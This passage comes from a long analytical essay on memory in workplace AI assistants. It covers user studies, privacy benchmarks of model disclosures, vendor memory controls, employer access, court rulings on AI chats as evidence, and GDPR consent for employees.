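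### What people expect and what they regret

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users about ChatGPT's memory. Most were students in their early twenties. Some thought the assistant forgot everything at the end of a conversation, and others thought it used their conversations to train the model. A third group described something close to the real process of extracting and summarising, and several people admitted they had no idea how it worked.

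At work, the first of these beliefs is probably the riskiest. An employee who thinks each conversation stays separate has little reason to leave out a client's name or a medical detail. Several interviewees did withhold information, including unpublished research and bank details.

Inference troubled participants in a different way, because they could not avoid it by choosing their words carefully. One compared it to "running naked". Others wanted the assistant to show them what it had inferred and how confident it was, and to let them delete the inference. The sample is too small and too young to represent office workers, and people's stated concerns don't always predict what they will type when they need help.

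For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 real incidents from 146 adults in the United States who had told an AI assistant something and later wished it would forget, and sorted them into 15 categories. Some categories, such as health and finances, are familiar from privacy law, but others are not, including negative self-image and tension with people outside the family. Some participants had overshared while distressed, short of sleep or drunk, but others had needed to disclose the information to get useful advice.

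In one of the researchers' examples, a user is happy for the assistant to remember that she works in technology but not that she is looking for another job while still employed. Both facts concern her career, so a filter that sorted information only by broad topic would treat them alike. The survey recruited only people who had already wanted an assistant to forget something, so its results can't be used to estimate how common that wish is.

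### Whether assistants withhold the right details

A sensitive note does less harm if the assistant uses it only where that is appropriate. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using ten fictional people with about 147 remembered details each, about subjects such as health, money, relationships and legal trouble. In each task, a model received all of one person's details and had to write a message for a stated purpose, such as asking a bank for a loan or updating a benefits record with the personnel department. Each person had about 46 tasks.

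For each task, the researchers had GPT-5 judge which details belonged in the message from the standpoint of three kinds of people: one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. A detail counted as necessary or inappropriate only if all three agreed. A typical task had about seven necessary details and 84 inappropriate ones.

The main measure, the violation rate, is the share of details that a model revealed at least once where they did not belong, across five drafts of every task. Generating more drafts raises this rate. A detail with probability *p* of appearing in any one draft has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of appearing in at least one of *n* drafts, so a 5 per cent chance per draft becomes about 23 per cent over five. The other measure is the average share of necessary details that the model included.

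| Model | Details revealed where inappropriate (per cent) | Necessary details included (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 57 |
| o3 | 39 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69 | 58 |

GPT-4o revealed the least but also left out the most necessary information. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, since the test measured it against its own judgements of what was appropriate. Its violation rate was 0.1 per cent with one task and one draft, 9.6 per cent over 40 tasks, and 25.1 per cent with five drafts of each of those tasks. A single message was unlikely to contain any particular inappropriate detail, but the chance grew with use, and office workers may use an assistant many times a day.

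In one task, the model had to explain a change in productivity to a performance review committee, which is close to what the account manager needs. GPT-5 revealed none of the health details that counted as inappropriate, but about a fifth of the inappropriate details about the person's schedule. In many tasks, the researchers saw models find the right subject and then say too much about it. In a message to the personnel department about benefits, a model mentioned a divorce and also gave the court's case number. The researchers suggest that training that rewards models for being helpful may encourage this, because including everything is one way to be sure of including what the reader needs.

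Telling GPT-5 to protect privacy reduced violations but also made it leave out more of what the recipient needed. Adding inappropriate details to memory increased violations without improving the messages, which is a reason to store less.

Two features of the test make its results hard to apply to a real office. The models received every memory at once, whereas many products retrieve only some, and nobody reviewed the messages before the researchers scored them. However, the scoring counted only details that a message stated in full, so it would have missed a hint about someone's illness.

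#### Tests with office data and newer work

*CIMemories* tested models from 2025 or earlier, and vendors have since released much stronger ones. Later research has examined related risks, but not in the newest models. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training on harmless material can make a model worse at separating necessary memories from inappropriate ones, as measured on the *CIMemories* tasks. This matters to companies that adapt a model to their own business. *PersistBench* examines how memories distort the answers that users themselves receive.

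Fu and colleagues' test most closely resembles office work, although it involved no saved memories or real workers. An AI agent searched simulated emails, calendars and meeting records, then wrote to someone on an employee's behalf. Each of the 125 scenarios contained four facts that the recipient needed and four that the agent should have withheld. Across nine models, between 16 and 51 per cent of messages included at least one fact that should have been withheld. DeepSeek-R1, which disclosed such facts least often, conveyed only about half of the facts that recipients needed.

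On average across the nine models, 40 per cent of messages to superiors contained at least one inappropriate fact, compared with 21 per cent of messages to subordinates. A self-assessment is also written to a superior. The models were again from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.2 both generated the scenarios and judged the results, so the difference between superiors and subordinates is more informative than the exact rates.

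### Three hard cases

#### A job search on a work account

The account manager might ask her work assistant to improve her CV and help her prepare for an interview at another firm, and the assistant could easily remember this. In Dash and colleagues' data, a user asked for questions to put to a potential employer, and ChatGPT stored a note that the user was preparing for an interview.

The employee gave the assistant this information to get help with a CV. If the assistant later includes "preparing to move to a competitor" in a development plan for her manager, both the recipient and the terms on which she shared the information have changed. The employer may have a fair complaint that she used company software to look for another job, but that complaint is about her use of the account and does not justify putting the information in the development plan.

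The case is harder if the assistant infers the job search. An account manager might update her CV because a client has asked for the team's qualifications as part of a bid. A note that she "is considering leaving" would then be false, and she could lose a promotion if it influenced what her manager read about her. The assistant should keep the new CV if she wants it to, and discard its guess about why she updated it.

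#### A note about a colleague's performance

Now suppose she asks for help with feedback for Tom, a colleague who missed two deadlines in April. The assistant saves "Tom often misses deadlines". Tom may have missed the deadlines because someone else sent him the figures late, but like the client who asked for the discount, he cannot correct the note.

It would be appropriate for the account manager to discuss the deadlines with Tom or his supervisor, but not for the assistant to blame Tom in an email to a client or advise the account manager months later to leave him out of a project. That advice would treat a remark about two events as a description of his character.

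A ban on notes about other people would go too far. An assistant that remembers which colleague reviews proposals uses information that the colleague expects others to have, for the purpose they expect. Whether a note breaches privacy depends on the type of information and the terms on which it was shared, so a system that only recognises names cannot separate acceptable notes from breaches.

Research provides little evidence of how often such notes occur. Jarin and colleagues gave the assistants information only about the account holder, and in the health audit Llama was instructed to treat most symptoms as the user's own. An employer that wanted to know what its assistants remember about Tom would have to search the memories stored for other users, which would create another privacy problem.

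#### A health condition inferred from scheduling requests

In the last case, the account manager never mentions her health. She asks the assistant to keep every second Tuesday afternoon free, moves her early meetings to late morning and declines a trip abroad. A system might infer from this that she is having regular treatment, or that she is pregnant.

The five parameters fit this case awkwardly because no one sent the health information. The employee sent calendar requests, and the system inferred a possible pregnancy from them. A sensible way to apply the theory is to classify an inference by what it reveals rather than by its source. A guess about pregnancy is then health information even if every clue was an ordinary calendar entry. This holds even if the guess is wrong, since a manager who believes it may still treat her differently.

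A filter that blocks health notes would still let through "Keep every second Tuesday afternoon free", because the instruction mentions no illness. A model that later reads this note alongside several others could infer an illness while writing an answer, without ever storing the inference. Still, an assistant can keep those afternoons free using the instruction alone, so it doesn't need to record a reason the user chose not to give.

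### The objection that the account belongs to the employer

An employer might answer all three cases in the same way. The company pays for the account and may have warned its staff that it can monitor what they type. On this view, a worker who knows this and still discusses her health or a job search has no expectation of privacy, and anyone who wants privacy can use a personal device.

The objection is right about some of the information. The client's discount was company business before the account manager typed it, and she cannot reasonably complain if a colleague who takes over the client learns of it. A clear warning also changes what people can expect and gives them a reason to keep a job search out of the assistant. But the objection applies poorly to Tom and the client, since neither chose what the account manager told her assistant. The account manager also kept quiet about her health,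 and that did not prevent the inference about it.

Owning an account does not settle which uses of its contents are appropriate. The employer also owns the personnel department's filing system, which has held her leave request since May, but that does not mean her manager may consult the request when deciding on her bonus. An employer is made up of many people with different jobs, and companies routinely restrict what those people may learn about one another. Who can open the memory depends on the product and its administrators, and the legal grounds for using it are a separate matter.

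Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from existing norms but allows people to ask whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. This matters because a defender of the objection could respond that norms change. If enough companies announced that anything in an assistant's memory may count towards a review, workers would come to expect it, and the practice might then seem to satisfy contextual integrity. But confidential leave requests exist so that people can get treatment and the company can plan for their absence. If the reasons for leave began to appear in performance reviews, workers would have grounds to hide them or put off treatment, and the company would plan with worse information.

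An employer may still look in some cases. If a client's prices leaked, an investigator might have good reason to read the account manager's notes about that client. But if the investigator came across the note about her treatment and mentioned it to her manager, that would be a new flow of information, which the reason for the search would not justify.

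## Who can read, keep and delete the memory

An investigator can find the note about the account manager's treatment only if her employer's software makes such notes searchable. Vendors tend to discuss this as a matter of "control". In one guide, Google Cloud tells Gemini Enterprise users, "You're always in control of your personal information," but later explains that they cannot turn off the core memory feature.

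Control over an assistant's memory covers five different powers: switching memory on or off, seeing what is stored, correcting it, deleting it, and searching or exporting it in bulk. Someone can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a worker who deletes a note may be unable to stop the assistant from writing a similar one the next day. An administrator may be able to search every note in the company but not correct a false one.

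### Five powers in six products

Vendors revise their rules often, so each row of the table below gives the date of the documentation. OpenAI spreads the rules for ChatGPT over several pages. *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* covers the plan formerly called Team, and *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* covers the plan for larger organisations. *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* (August 2026) describes what an administrator may do with an employee's data. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) announced a compliance tool that gives workspace owners a record of conversations, uploaded files and memories. Glean's *Configure memory settings* covers Glean's assistant.

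| Product | Source and date | Switching on or off | Seeing and correcting | Deleting | Searching or exporting in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft, May 2026 | On by default; the administrator or the worker can turn it off | The worker, for saved memories | The worker or the administrator | The administrator, except for custom instructions |
| ChatGPT Business | OpenAI, July 2026 | The worker, or the owner for everyone | The worker, for her own account | The worker; the owner deletes everyone's saved memories by turning memory off | The administrator may be able to export account data |
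| ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI, December 2026 | The administrator decides which roles may use it | The worker, for her own account | The worker; the administrator may also delete account data | The owner, through the compliance tool |
| Gemini Enterprise | Google Cloud, March 2026 | On by default; only the administrator can turn it off entirely | The worker, for saved memories | The worker, for saved memories | Not covered in the guide |
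| Claude Team and Enterprise | Anthropic, August 2026 | Off by default; once the owner turns it on, each worker decides | The worker; the owner cannot view or edit individual memories | The worker; the owner deletes everyone's by turning memory off | The owner, through data exports |
| Glean | Glean, November 2026 | Inferred memories on by default; the administrator can turn them off, but not saved memories | The worker | The worker; deleting a user also deletes that user's memory | Audit logs record memory operations; no search of the contents described |

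The default setting determines whether an assistant keeps notes on a worker who never changes it, but leaving it unchanged may not amount to consent. Claude is the most cautious of the six assistants. Even after an owner turns memory on, a worker can let Claude save health matters and other sensitive topics only if the owner separately allows it. Copilot's administrators can turn memory off but cannot keep particular kinds of information out of it.

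A worker using Gemini Enterprise cannot turn off the core feature, but she can leave it little to work with by stopping the assistant from learning from her past conversations, disconnecting her email and calendar, and telling it not to use her saved memories. Google Cloud says that Gemini stops gathering insights from a disconnected source, but does not say that it discards the insights it has already gathered. In Glean, each worker decides which memories to save, so an employer that wants no stored notes about its staff cannot enforce this through the settings.

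Turning memory off for a whole company also affects existing notes differently in each product. In Claude, it permanently deletes everyone's memory at once. In Copilot, saved memories stay in storage unused, while details inferred from chat history are deleted after 30 days. An administrator who turned memory off for a week to investigate a fault would therefore delete months of notes in Claude but almost none in Copilot.

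### Copilot's memory and the company's records

Microsoft keeps Copilot's memories in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. An administrator can search, export and delete them with Microsoft's compliance tools, chiefly Purview. Memories share a technical category with the user's address-book contacts, so searches and exports include both.

In May 2026, the company's other record-keeping rules did not apply to memory. Many employers have a retention policy, which sets how long the company keeps a type of record. If the account manager's employer deletes Copilot chats after three months, her April conversation about the discount disappears in July, but a saved memory of the discount stays until someone deletes it. Legal holds, which stop people destroying records that a court may need, don't cover memories either, according to Collab365's *Microsoft releases guide for collecting Copilot data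 in eDiscovery searches*. She could delete the memory during a lawsuit with that client, and Purview would have no audit entry for the deletion because it does not log memory actions.

In an August roadmap entry, Microsoft (2026) described retention settings for Copilot memory that would also preserve earlier versions of each item. Microsoft planned to release the feature in September but still listed it as in development. If it works as described, a worker who corrects a false note will change what Copilot uses, but an investigator will still be able to read the false version.

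The rest of the May description is probably less out of date. In a notice it last revised on 1 September 2026, Microsoft (2025) said that personalisation based on chat history was scheduled to reach all customers by late October and that administrators' controls would not change.

The summaries that Copilot builds from email, chats and meetings are harder for a worker to delete, because users can only manage or delete them by deleting the source data (Microsoft, 2025). To remove a highlight about her leave, the account manager would have to delete her email to the personnel department, which she may need as proof that she asked.

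### Private from colleagues, open to the employer

Two of Anthropic's statements about Claude seem to conflict. It says that owners "can't view or edit a user's individual memories", but also that memory entries are part of an organisation's standard data export, which administrators can read.

Most likely, the first statement refers to what owners can see in Claude's settings and the second to what they can export. An owner will find no settings page listing the account manager's notes, but can read them by exporting the organisation's data. The restriction prevents casual browsing and stops an owner from rewriting what Claude remembers about her. It does not keep the notes confidential from her employer, although a worker who read only the first statement might think so. Anthropic logs access to memory entries as it does access to conversations, which may help an organisation find out who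 has looked at them.

An administrator may be able to access, export, retain and delete the data in a managed account, depending on the employer's configuration and the law. The administrator may also opt in to sharing the data with OpenAI to improve its models. OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business* tells users that they have their own chat history and choose what to share. This is true of sharing with teammates, but it could mislead users about what administrators can access.

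Until May 2026, OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms stated that only end users could view their conversations. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI changed this on 28 May. The new terms said that administrators "can view, access, export, and delete" those conversations and that they control how long the workspace keeps its data. ConductAtlas also recorded a July revision, which says that administrators "can control" retention.

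The Ledger's *OpenAI Gives Workspace Admins The Keys To Employee Chats* compares the old and new terms and concludes that workers can no longer assume their chats are theirs alone. For large companies, the practical change was probably smaller than the headline suggests, because OpenAI had offered Enterprise owners a record of conversations and memories since 2024. The old terms therefore already implied more privacy than the product provided.

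### What "forget" can mean

Suppose the account manager regrets her May conversation about treatment and wants the assistant to forget it. Depending on the product and the button she presses, the information may be hidden from her, stop influencing answers, be deleted from the assistant's memory or be deleted from every record. Most people would expect deletion from every record, which is the hardest to achieve.

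Deleting a chat in Google's Gemini app, a separate product from Gemini Enterprise, doesn't always delete the data. Some companies keep Gemini data in Vault, Google's service for retaining and searching company records. When a worker there deletes a chat, the app removes it from her view but keeps the data for as long as the Vault rules require, according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*. The app also displays a warning that her activity "might still be visible" to administrators. At companies without Vault, deleting a chat also deletes its data.

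Turning memory off may stop the assistant from using a note but not delete it. Copilot keeps saved memories when a worker turns the feature off, and Claude keeps its notes if she pauses memory instead of resetting it. If she turns memory back on a year later, a note about her treatment will still be available when she writes her next self-assessment.

Deleting a saved note doesn't remove the original conversation from the chat log, and the note often remains if the worker deletes only the conversation. Copilot's saved memories remain after the chats they came from are deleted. Under Claude's earlier design, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the daily summary, but the separate notes Claude now writes stay until the worker deletes them. Details that Copilot infers from chat history disappear within seven days, but only if the user deletes every chat in which the information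 came up.

To remove the treatment from every record, the account manager would have to delete the note, the May chat, any other chat that mentions it and her email to the personnel department. She would then depend on OpenAI and her employer to delete their copies. OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them longer or it considers keeping them reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. An export that her employer made in June would still contain the chats. She could not easily check that everything was gone, because a memory page may not list everything, as Jarin and colleagues found.

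An employer can permanently erase all the conversations and memories in a ChatGPT Business workspace by deleting the workspace. Cancelling the subscription does not erase them, because OpenAI keeps the data so that users can regain access if the employer resubscribes.

#### Temporary chats

A temporary chat is better than deletion at keeping details from resurfacing awkwardly in a later draft, but it offers much less protection from the employer. Copilot administrators can find temporary chats in Purview just as they find ordinary ones. Claude's temporary chats, called incognito chats, are kept for at least 30 days and included in an organisation's data exports. The Gemini app logs no data for temporary chats at companies without Vault, but at companies with Vault it logs them and retains them under the employer's rules.

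A name like "incognito chat" may mislead someone who has used a browser's private window into expecting the chat to leave little trace. She may then use it for the subjects she least wants her employer to read about. She would do better to discuss those subjects on a personal account and device.

### When a personal account becomes a work account

A worker who accepts an invitation to a ChatGPT Business workspace can end that separation by merging her personal account into the workspace. OpenAI then moves all her conversations and memories to the Business workspace and permanently deletes the personal one. She cannot undo the merge, and ChatGPT continues to use the old memories in her work.

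Suppose the account manager had used ChatGPT privately for two years before her employer adopted it, and had asked about her symptoms, her mortgage and jobs at other firms. If her personal account is merged into her employer's workspace, an administrator may be able to read and export those conversations. If the workspace owner later turns memory off, she loses the saved memories she brought with her. If she changes jobs, she no longer has a separate personal account to go back to.

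If an employee declines to merge her personal ChatGPT account into the company workspace, her personal conversations and memories stay private from the workspace. ChatGPT also lets people switch between a personal and a work account while signed in to both, and each keeps its own chats, files and memory. An Enterprise owner can block this switching, perhaps to stop staff pasting company material into personal accounts. Even without a merge, OpenAI may tell an employer that a personal account exists if it uses a work email address, according to a clause of OpenAI's privacy policy that ConductAtlas reproduces.

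### Why employers want access

Some of an employer's reasons for access to the memory are hard to dispute. A company that expects a lawsuit over a client's contract must preserve relevant records, and a company whose prices have leaked needs to find out how. Firms in finance, healthcare and law have to meet logging and audit requirements, and OpenAI intended its compliance tool for these firms.

Employers may also need access to protect someone else's privacy. If Tom, the colleague who missed two deadlines, used the GDPR to ask what the company had recorded about him, some of that information might be in the account manager's stored notes. For such requests, Microsoft directs administrators to the same search tools they use for investigations.

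An administrator can use the same tool to search for a leaked price or for the word "pregnant". In guidance from July 2025, Microsoft suggested searching Copilot prompts and responses for keywords "that might be inappropriate", which an administrator can do without suspecting anyone in particular. The law firm Ogletree Deakins advises that employers may want to monitor staff's conversations with AI to protect confidential legal advice. That aim is reasonable, but the monitoring would also pick up questions about illness or a job search.

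Searches can also expand. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a case at a BT contact centre in Dundee, where the company reviewed three months of Teams messages after one report of misuse and dismissed two employees. Both won claims for unfair dismissal. The messages were to other people, but a search of an AI assistant's memory could expand in the same way, and the notes might cover a longer period.

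The law limits some of this. In July 2026, a court in The Hague set aside a dismissal based on an employer's covert analysis of login times. Law & More's *Login monitoring and summary dismissal* concludes from the case that an employer should have a concrete reason for monitoring, inform employees in advance and use the least intrusive means available. If the same conditions applied to an assistant's memory, searching it for one client's name would be easier to justify than reading everything it had stored about a worker. In Britain, a government consultation on workplace monitoring, which closed on 30 September 2026, offered a choice between a statutory code, a duty to consult unions before introducing the technology, and guidance without legal force.

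### AI chats as evidence

Courts have started to decide when one side in a dispute can obtain the other's conversations with an assistant. The American rulings depend largely on two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication between a client and a lawyer. The work-product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, even if they never send it to a lawyer.

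In February 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that chatbot conversations are not protected like conversations with a lawyer, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Rules AI Chatbot Conversations Can Be Seized as Evidence* (2026). The case was criminal, but *A Court Just Confirmed What Employers Need to Hear*, from the law firm Shipman & Goodwin, advises companies facing an employee's claim to request that employee's AI conversations, on the grounds that prompts often reveal more than the finished complaint.

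Other judges have protected such material:

- In an employment case, a federal court refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over information about her use of AI in the lawsuit. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* reports that the judge found the request late, irrelevant, disproportionate and aimed at protected work product.
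- On 3 June 2026, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read a set of disputed ChatGPT conversations in private and ruled that such conversations can qualify as work product even when the user is not a lawyer, as Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) explains.
- A New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records for a similar reason, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

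Lawyers disagree about how much the decisions conflict. Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against You in a Lawsuit?* describes two federal rulings as nearly opposite, while the Employer Handbook says the employment ruling doesn't conflict with the criminal case. The second view is easier to defend, because a conversation that doesn't count as a talk with a lawyer can still count as preparation for a lawsuit. Either way, the protective rulings would do little for the account manager's ordinary chats, because she was not preparing for a lawsuit when she discussed the discount or asked about leave.

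A Dutch court was stricter about legal advice, finding that sharing information with ChatGPT had broken the confidentiality that legal privilege depends on before the information reached a lawyer. CMS's *One prompt can cost you privilege* notes that this was a first-instance decision and that another judge might disagree.

Employers' conversations with an assistant can also become evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* describes a hypothetical manager who asks an assistant how to dismiss a pregnant employee without being sued. Even if the manager had legitimate grounds for the dismissal, the employee's lawyers could use the question to argue that those grounds were a pretext.

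All these disputes concerned conversations or the use of AI, not an assistant's memory. Memory would be weaker evidence in one respect, because a note such as "is considering leaving" may be only the assistant's guess, while a chat log contains what the worker typed. A court would want to read the conversation behind the note to judge whether it was fair, but in Copilot and Claude the note can remain after that conversation is gone. Glean logs memory operations, which might at least show when a note appeared. An employer that relies on such notes in a dispute should therefore keep the conversations behind them, even though this means keeping more of what its workers typed.

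### Discipline over AI chats

The clearest documented case of an employer punishing someone for what they wrote in AI chats comes from the Netherlands. A consultant on sick leave used ChatGPT on his work laptop to assess his legal position and how much severance pay he might get. His employer checked the laptop, found the chats and dismissed him immediately. CMS's *AI, work pressure and conduct* dates what appears to be the same case to 27 February 2026, in the Zeeland-West-Brabant District Court. The court found his use of the laptop blameworthy but not serious enough to justify immediate dismissal, and awarded him the equivalent of £6,517, according to IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026).

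The employer found those chats on a device, without needing an administrator's search tool, and the assistant's memory played no reported part. This may be why Illingworth could write in September that no employer had been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into an enterprise AI tool. The Dutch case is still similar enough to concern anyone who looks up their employment rights on a work account.

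A Chinese case that sounds similar was about an employee's use of AI, not about anything she had told an assistant about herself. An insurance company in Beijing dismissed Ms Wu, an in-house legal officer, for uploading a table of audit findings to an outside AI platform that a manager had recommended to her. The court ordered the company to take her back. According to 中国之声's *员工借助AI辅助办公遭辞退* (2026), the court found that she had not meant to leak anything, that no company rule clearly banned such tools, and that the company had not proved any leak or loss.

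No published case appears to show an employer disciplining a worker over a note in an assistant's memory. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because memory in office assistants is new and a manager can act on such a note without mentioning it, by passing the worker over for a promotion or a client.

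## Whether a worker can consent

An employer that passed the account manager over because of a note in her assistant's memory might respond to her complaint by arguing that she had consented. The company announced the feature by email, and she left the switch on the settings page untouched from March to June. This argument nearly always fails under European data protection law, but in most of the United States the employer would have little need to make it.

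### What counts as consent

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication that someone agrees to the use of their data. Consent that fails any one of these four conditions is invalid, according to *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a checklist from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators.

Consent is informed if the worker learns beforehand who is responsible for the data, what kind of data they will use and why, and that she can withdraw her consent. It is specific if she can accept one purpose and refuse another, and a purpose such as "improving user experience" is too vague. It is free if she can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. It is unambiguous if she does something to show she agrees, such as ticking a box, because silence and inactivity don't count. Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing,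 and the employer must then stop using the data. She must agree expressly, for example in writing, to the use of health data and other sensitive data.

Much of what happens when a company introduces an assistant resembles consent. The email announcing the memory feature gave the account manager notice but did not ask for her agreement. When she left the feature on, she accepted a default, perhaps because she liked it and perhaps because she never opened the settings. If she had told the assistant not to save health matters, she would have made an active choice, but only about how the assistant should behave, which people can do even if they never agreed to the system.

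### "She could have switched it off"

Spelled out, the employer's argument has five premises:

1. She knew what the memory kept and who could read it.
2. She could switch it off.
3. Switching it off would have cost her nothing.
4. By leaving it on, she agreed to it.
5. Her agreement covered the use her employer later made of it.

She may well not have known what the assistant kept. Some ChatGPT users interviewed about memory thought it forgot everything between conversations. Better information would help only up to a point. Xu and colleagues argue that inference and connected accounts make it hard for people to predict what will later happen to something they say.

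In most products she could have switched memory off. But as Xu and colleagues point out, doing so also loses the details a user wants the assistant to keep, and deleting single notes requires finding them first. A temporary chat would have kept her leave out of memory, but she would have had to choose it before she started typing.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) give two examples of what people lose when they withdraw consent. In one, a shopper withdraws consent to personalised offers and goes back to receiving general discounts. The regulators see no harm in this because she has lost only a permissible incentive. In the other, someone stops a lifestyle app from reading the phone's motion sensor, which the app doesn't need, and the app then works only to a limited extent. The regulators conclude that this user's consent was never valid. An account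 manager who turns off an assistant's memory and only has to ask for one-page memos again is in the shopper's position. She would be closer to the app user if turning off memory also disabled search across her files.

The fourth premise is the weakest in European law. In Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, wrote that an employee who leaves default settings unchanged has generally not given specific consent. Silence often does express agreement, as when a chair proposes a new time for a meeting and asks whether anyone objects, an example the philosopher A. John Simmons gave in the 1970s. But the people in that room know they have been asked something, have a moment to answer, and can easily object. Nobody asked the account manager anything, so the lack of consent is more than a legal technicality.

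Even if she had agreed to let the assistant store memories, that would not mean she had agreed to their use in a promotion decision, which is a separate purpose.

The argument for consent is stronger when a worker has asked the assistant to save a memory. When she types "remember that I prefer one-page memos", she takes an active step, knows what the note contains, and can delete it later. Even so, an employee may not be free enough for her employer to rely on her agreement.

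### Why European regulators distrust consent at work

An employer that asks a worker for consent also has the power to promote or dismiss them. The European Data Protection Board reasons in its guidelines that a worker is unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing or facing bad consequences. It concludes that the legal ground for most processing of staff data "cannot and should not be the consent of the employees".

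The Working Party applied the same reasoning to fitness trackers that employers give their staff. It thought employees' consent to having their health data monitored was very unlikely to be valid, even if an outside company collected the data and gave the employer only overall trends. In its view, only the employee should be able to see the readings.

Regulators accept a worker's consent in exceptional cases. In the EDPB's example, before a film crew comes to an office, the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Those who mind get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day, and refusing has no consequences at all. An employer must meet that standard and prove that it did.

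The Greek regulator fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000 for relying on its staff's consent where that was not appropriate, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, the regulator also takes the position that an employer that has chosen consent as its legal ground cannot switch to a different one when a worker withdraws consent. An employer that asks everyone to click "I agree" to memory, while planning to keep the notes of those who refuse, therefore takes a legal risk and misleads its staff.

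The rule stops an employer from using a worker's consent to justify what it does with the notes, so the company has to show that its use of them is reasonable whether or not she agreed. She can still use memory under the rule. A worker who likes the feature might nevertheless find it patronising for a regulator to tell her that her agreement doesn't count.

### The employer's other legal grounds

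Consent is one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data. An employer can also rely on its contract with the worker, but only for data it strictly needs to perform that contract, such as the bank details it uses to pay her. A third ground is a legal obligation, such as calculating tax. Neither the contract nor a legal obligation covers an AI assistant's note about memos, so the remaining option is usually legitimate interests, which the law firm Stevens & Bolton describes as the most flexible ground.

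The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), which the regulators issued for public consultation, analyse legitimate interest as a ground for processing personal data. Stevens & Bolton summarises the test as three conditions: the employer or someone else must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the worker's interests and rights must not outweigh it. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that the interest can be purely commercial, but the regulators warn against treating the ground as an "open door", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024).

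For the account manager, the result of the test varies from note to note. The last column below is a reasoned guess, since no court has ruled on such a case.

| Note and its use | Employer's interest | Is the note necessary? | Her interests | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers one-page memos", for drafting | Faster drafts | Arguably; custom instructions would also work | Barely affected | Lawful |
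| The client's discount, for the next renewal | Continuity with the client | Yes, for those who work on the account | Barely affected | Lawful |
| Her medical treatment, for a self-assessment | A complete record of the half-year | No; the dates of her leave are enough | Strongly affected | Unlawful |
| "Relies on discounts to keep clients", for a promotion | Choosing able staff | No; sales records are more reliable | Strongly affected, since the guess may be false | Unlawful |

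The GDPR also prohibits the use of health data, including information about her treatment, unless a special exception applies, and a legitimate interest is not one of them. Employment law may let the personnel department use her leave request to arrange her absence, but that permission doesn't cover an assistant that brings up the treatment while drafting something else.

An employer that passes the test still has to limit the intrusion, and the worker can object on grounds relating to her situation. The Working Party's advice on company cars is a useful model. If staff may also use the cars privately, they should be able to turn off location tracking, for example when they visit a doctor. Outside working hours, the system can hide the car's location from the employer unless the car leaves a predefined region. For online office software, the Working Party recommended private spaces that the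 employer may not open, and said employers should not read calendar appointments marked private.

An assistant's closest equivalent to turning off the tracker is a temporary chat, but in several products the employer can still search or export it. A vendor could follow the car example more closely by keeping memories out of administrators' searches until someone records a specific reason, such as investigating a leaked price.

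### Duties that apply without consent

Whichever legal basis the employer chooses, the GDPR gives the worker rights over the data held about her. Personal data must be accurate and up to date, and she can have errors corrected. Loomba and Leong treat a false inference in an assistant's memory as an accuracy problem of this kind. But a guess is harder to correct than an address. If the note reads "is considering leaving", she can deny it but can hardly prove it false, so the cleanest correction is to delete the note.

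A worker also has a right to a copy of her data. Drivers for Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola used this right to find out how the companies' software matched, priced and rated them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. The worker's right to erasure is weaker: she can demand it if her employer no longer needs the data or had no right to use them, but not if the employer needs them to defend a lawsuit.

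An employer must assess the impact in advance if its use of data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the employer finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. For an assistant with memory, a useful assessment would cover what the system infers, who can search the notes, what happens when a note is false, and whether a less intrusive setting would be enough. The Working Party advised choosing the most privacy-friendly option for tracking devices, which for an assistant would suggest starting with inferred memory switched off.

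SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, published such an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2024 and advised its members not to use it for the time being. After Microsoft made changes, SURF lowered its rating from high to medium risk in September 2025 but remained concerned about inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers. The first assessment predates Copilot's memory, which can carry such errors into later conversations.

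#### Works councils

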